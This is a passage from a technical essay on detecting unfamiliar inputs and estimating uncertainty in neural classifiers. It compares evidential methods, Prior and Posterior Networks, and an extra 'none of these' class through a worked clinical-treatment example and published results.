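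| Patient and loss | Parameters | Probability of B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, original order | (0.28, 0.17, 0.28) | 23% | 0.62 |
| Midpoint, reversed order | (49.5, 1, 49.5) | 1% | 0.009 |
| Unfamiliar patient, either order | (1, 1, 1) | 33% | 0.27 |

In the original order, the network would learn to give B a probability of 23% for patients to whom it never applies. This is one reason to add ordinary cross-entropy to the loss, as Malinin and Gales did for photographs. Mutual information would also make the midpoint, where the clinic has records, look less familiar than (10, 10). That is probably why mutual information ranked noisy digits the wrong way round in their experiment, where they trained without the cross-entropy term.

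### Learning uncertainty from labels alone

Evidential deep learning methods train one network to output a distribution over lists of probabilities. Several of them train only on labelled familiar inputs, without stand-ins for unfamiliar ones, and add a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the flat distribution (1, 1, 1). The penalty is meant to keep the output flat except where the network has evidence.

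Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that a network can't learn from such a loss how uncertain its probability estimates are. From patient records, a network can learn the probability that a treatment works, because the share of successes among similar patients estimates it. But each kind of patient has only one true list of probabilities, so the records contain no sample of lists from which the network could learn how widely the plausible lists should spread.

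Without the penalty, the loss rewards false certainty. Suppose two treatments each work for half of some group of patients. A network that is certain of the probabilities (50%, 50%) has an average loss of 0.69, while one that spreads its belief evenly over all possible pairs of probabilities has an average loss of 1. These losses are the same whether the network has seen four such patients or four million, so the certain network has the lower loss even when it has little evidence.

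With the penalty, the answer depends on λ. Bengs and colleagues simulated coin tosses and computed the distribution with the lowest loss, measuring its spread on a scale from 0 for complete certainty to about 10 for a flat distribution. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the spread was 0 with no penalty, 4.9 with λ = 0.1, 6.4 with λ = 1 and 8.2 with λ = 10. The spread fell as the number of tosses grew, but for any given number it depended mainly on λ. Results were similar for a coin that came up heads 5% of the time.

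Shen and colleagues found mistakes in two of the proofs in that paper, which treat the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as zero when it is minus infinity. One of the theorems fails once this is corrected. Their own result is stronger than the other. They show that several evidential losses, including the reversed Prior Network loss, amount to the same thing on familiar inputs, and that with unlimited data the best output is

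α(x) = (1, 1, 1) + (1/λ) · p(y|x)

The number of records does not appear in this formula. With λ = 0.01, a patient at the centre of cluster A gets (101, 1, 1), and adding records does not change the spread of that distribution. With λ = 1, the same patient gets (2, 1, 1), so the probability of treatment A is 50%. In their experiments on photographs, the supposed epistemic uncertainty of these methods stayed almost constant as the training set grew, while accuracy rose.

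*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compares the learned distribution with a reference, which is how much the prediction would vary if somebody collected new training data many times. As Shen and colleagues summarise it, there is always some setting of λ for which the two differ. The clinic's variation over sets of 30 records is this kind of reference, and the recommendation at (10, 10) almost never changed from one set to another. So a network that matched the reference would still be almost certain about the unfamiliar patient.

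The criticism is less damaging for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues compare these methods to energy-based detectors, which are trained so that the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits is high on familiar inputs and low on stand-ins. Without such training, this score rises with distance in the clinic's ideal classifier. A Prior Network with the targets above would score 4.6 for familiar patients and 1.1 for stand-ins. These scores can separate the two groups even if they don't measure how much the network has learned. Consistent with this, detection on photographs was best with very small values of λ, which push the two scores further apart.

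Without stand-ins, nothing in the loss fixes the Dirichlet parameters for a patient at (10, 10). Posterior Networks set them using a density model. Each parameter is 1 plus the product of the number of records in the class and the density of the input's features within that class. With 100 records per treatment and the measurements themselves as features, a patient at the centre of cluster A gets (16.9, 1, 1), and the patient at (10, 10) gets (1, 1, 1). This is the right answer, but it depends entirely on the density, so the method has the same weaknesses as feature densities. Shen and colleagues found that density models may perform poorly even with moderately many dimensions. On real images, neither density models nor stand-ins gave evidential methods a clear advantage over the versions without them.

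Their own proposal returns to averaging: they train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. This method detected unfamiliar photographs better than the other evidential methods, especially with 100 familiar classes, but it takes more computation because it requires training several networks first. It also relies on the networks disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs, which the clinic's linear classifiers did not do at (10, 10).

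### A "none of these" class

The classifier can also be trained to put the stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs in a fourth class, "none of these", and patients assigned to that class are referred. An ordinary fourth logit doesn't guarantee that the classifier will choose this class far from the data, because in a ReLU network all four logits are eventually linear along a ray and any of them may be the largest.

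Rashid and colleagues change the formula for the extra logit. If G(x) is the list of features in the last hidden layer, each ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the extra one is a weighted sum of their squares:

z_none = w · G(x)² + b, with every weight in w positive

The squares of the features grow faster than the features, so if the features grow without limit, the extra logit eventually exceeds all the others. A ReLU network provably predicts "none of these" far enough out in almost every direction, under a condition like the one in the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

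In the clinic this formula is more than a trick. Suppose again that one patient in a million comes from outside the three clusters and could be anywhere in a square 100 units on a side. Bayes' rule then gives the extra class the logit

z_none = |x|²/2 − 12.1

alongside the usual 4(u_k·x) for the treatments. This has exactly the proposed form, with the two measurements as features. The squared term is the one that cancelled when softmax divided by the sum, and it returns because outsiders don't share it. At (10, 10) the extra logit is 87.9 and A's is 40, so the probability of treatment A drops to about 2 in 10^21. "None of these" beats every treatment exactly when the patient's squared distance from the nearest centre exceeds 40.2. The extra class is therefore a distance check, with a limit that follows from how rare the clinic believes outsiders to be.

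Rashid and colleagues trained their extra class on 300,000 assorted images that stood in for unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the share of unfamiliar inputs that each method mistook for familiar when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. The realistic column is an average over six sets of unfamiliar inputs, two of which are noise of ordinary brightness.

| Method | 10 classes, scaled-up noise | 10 classes, realistic | 100 classes, scaled-up noise | 100 classes, realistic |
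|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 100% | 51% | 100% | 77% |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0% | 38% | 0% | 66% |
| Training for equal probabilities on stand-ins | 100% | 12% | 100% | 60% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 6% | 20% | 28% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6% | 0% | 26% |

The 20% for the ordinary extra class is an average over five training runs whose results varied widely, which fits the lack of a guarantee. The squared features remove this problem without making detection worse on realistic images. The success on realistic images comes from the stand-ins, since DDU, which doesn't use any, also catches all the scaled-up noise but misses far more realistic images.

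The stronger guarantee requires features that grow with distance. If the clinic's network rescales every patient's features to a length of 4, |x|²/2 is always 8 and the extra logit is −4.1 for every patient. A patient at (10, 10) then has a logit of 11.3 for A, so the clinic would again give treatment A.

### How well the stand-ins must match

In a deliberately small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an ordinary extra class for "none of these" whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, the network they trained to be unsure about unrelated images got no better at detecting handwritten digits, which look nothing like those images.

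The results of Hein and colleagues fit this pattern, since training on noise made their network less confident about house numbers but not about other photographs. The Prior Network had much more suitable stand-ins, because the unfamiliar images used in training and in testing were all small photographs of objects outside the ten classes. Its results show what a developer can achieve by correctly guessing what kind of unfamiliar input the classifier will receive.

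With two measurements, the clinic can scatter invented patients over the whole region that matters instead of guessing where to put them. A square from −12 to 12 contains only 576 unit squares. With 100 measurements, the corresponding region contains about 10^138 unit cubes, so any set of invented patients small enough to train on leaves nearly all of it empty. The classifier then has to generalise from the invented patients, just as it does from the real records. ACET searches near each invented patient for the input on which the classifier is most confident, which covers more of the region, but still only around the chosen examples.

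Li and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained only on familiar classes are the wrong tool for recognising unfamiliar inputs, because a classifier's confidence and features don't measure whether an input comes from a new source. Their conclusion is more about what these classifiers can guarantee than about how well they typically perform. Detection was almost perfect when a network pretrained on ImageNet was tested on images from very different datasets, and they recommend broad pretraining as a useful step. But a clinic should expect the hard cases they describe, since a patient from an unrecorded group still resembles other patients in most respects.

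The result for the patient at (10, 10) depends on which stand-ins the clinic chose. If it scattered them evenly over the square, a flexible classifier would give each treatment a probability of one third, a Prior Network would output roughly (1, 1, 1), and an extra class would get by far the highest probability. If the clinic instead used only ordinary records with one measurement entered in the wrong unit, most stand-ins would have one extreme value and one normal value, whereas this patient has two high values. An ordinary network would then have to extrapolate from examples that don't resemble the patient, and it might still recommend treatment A with near certainty.
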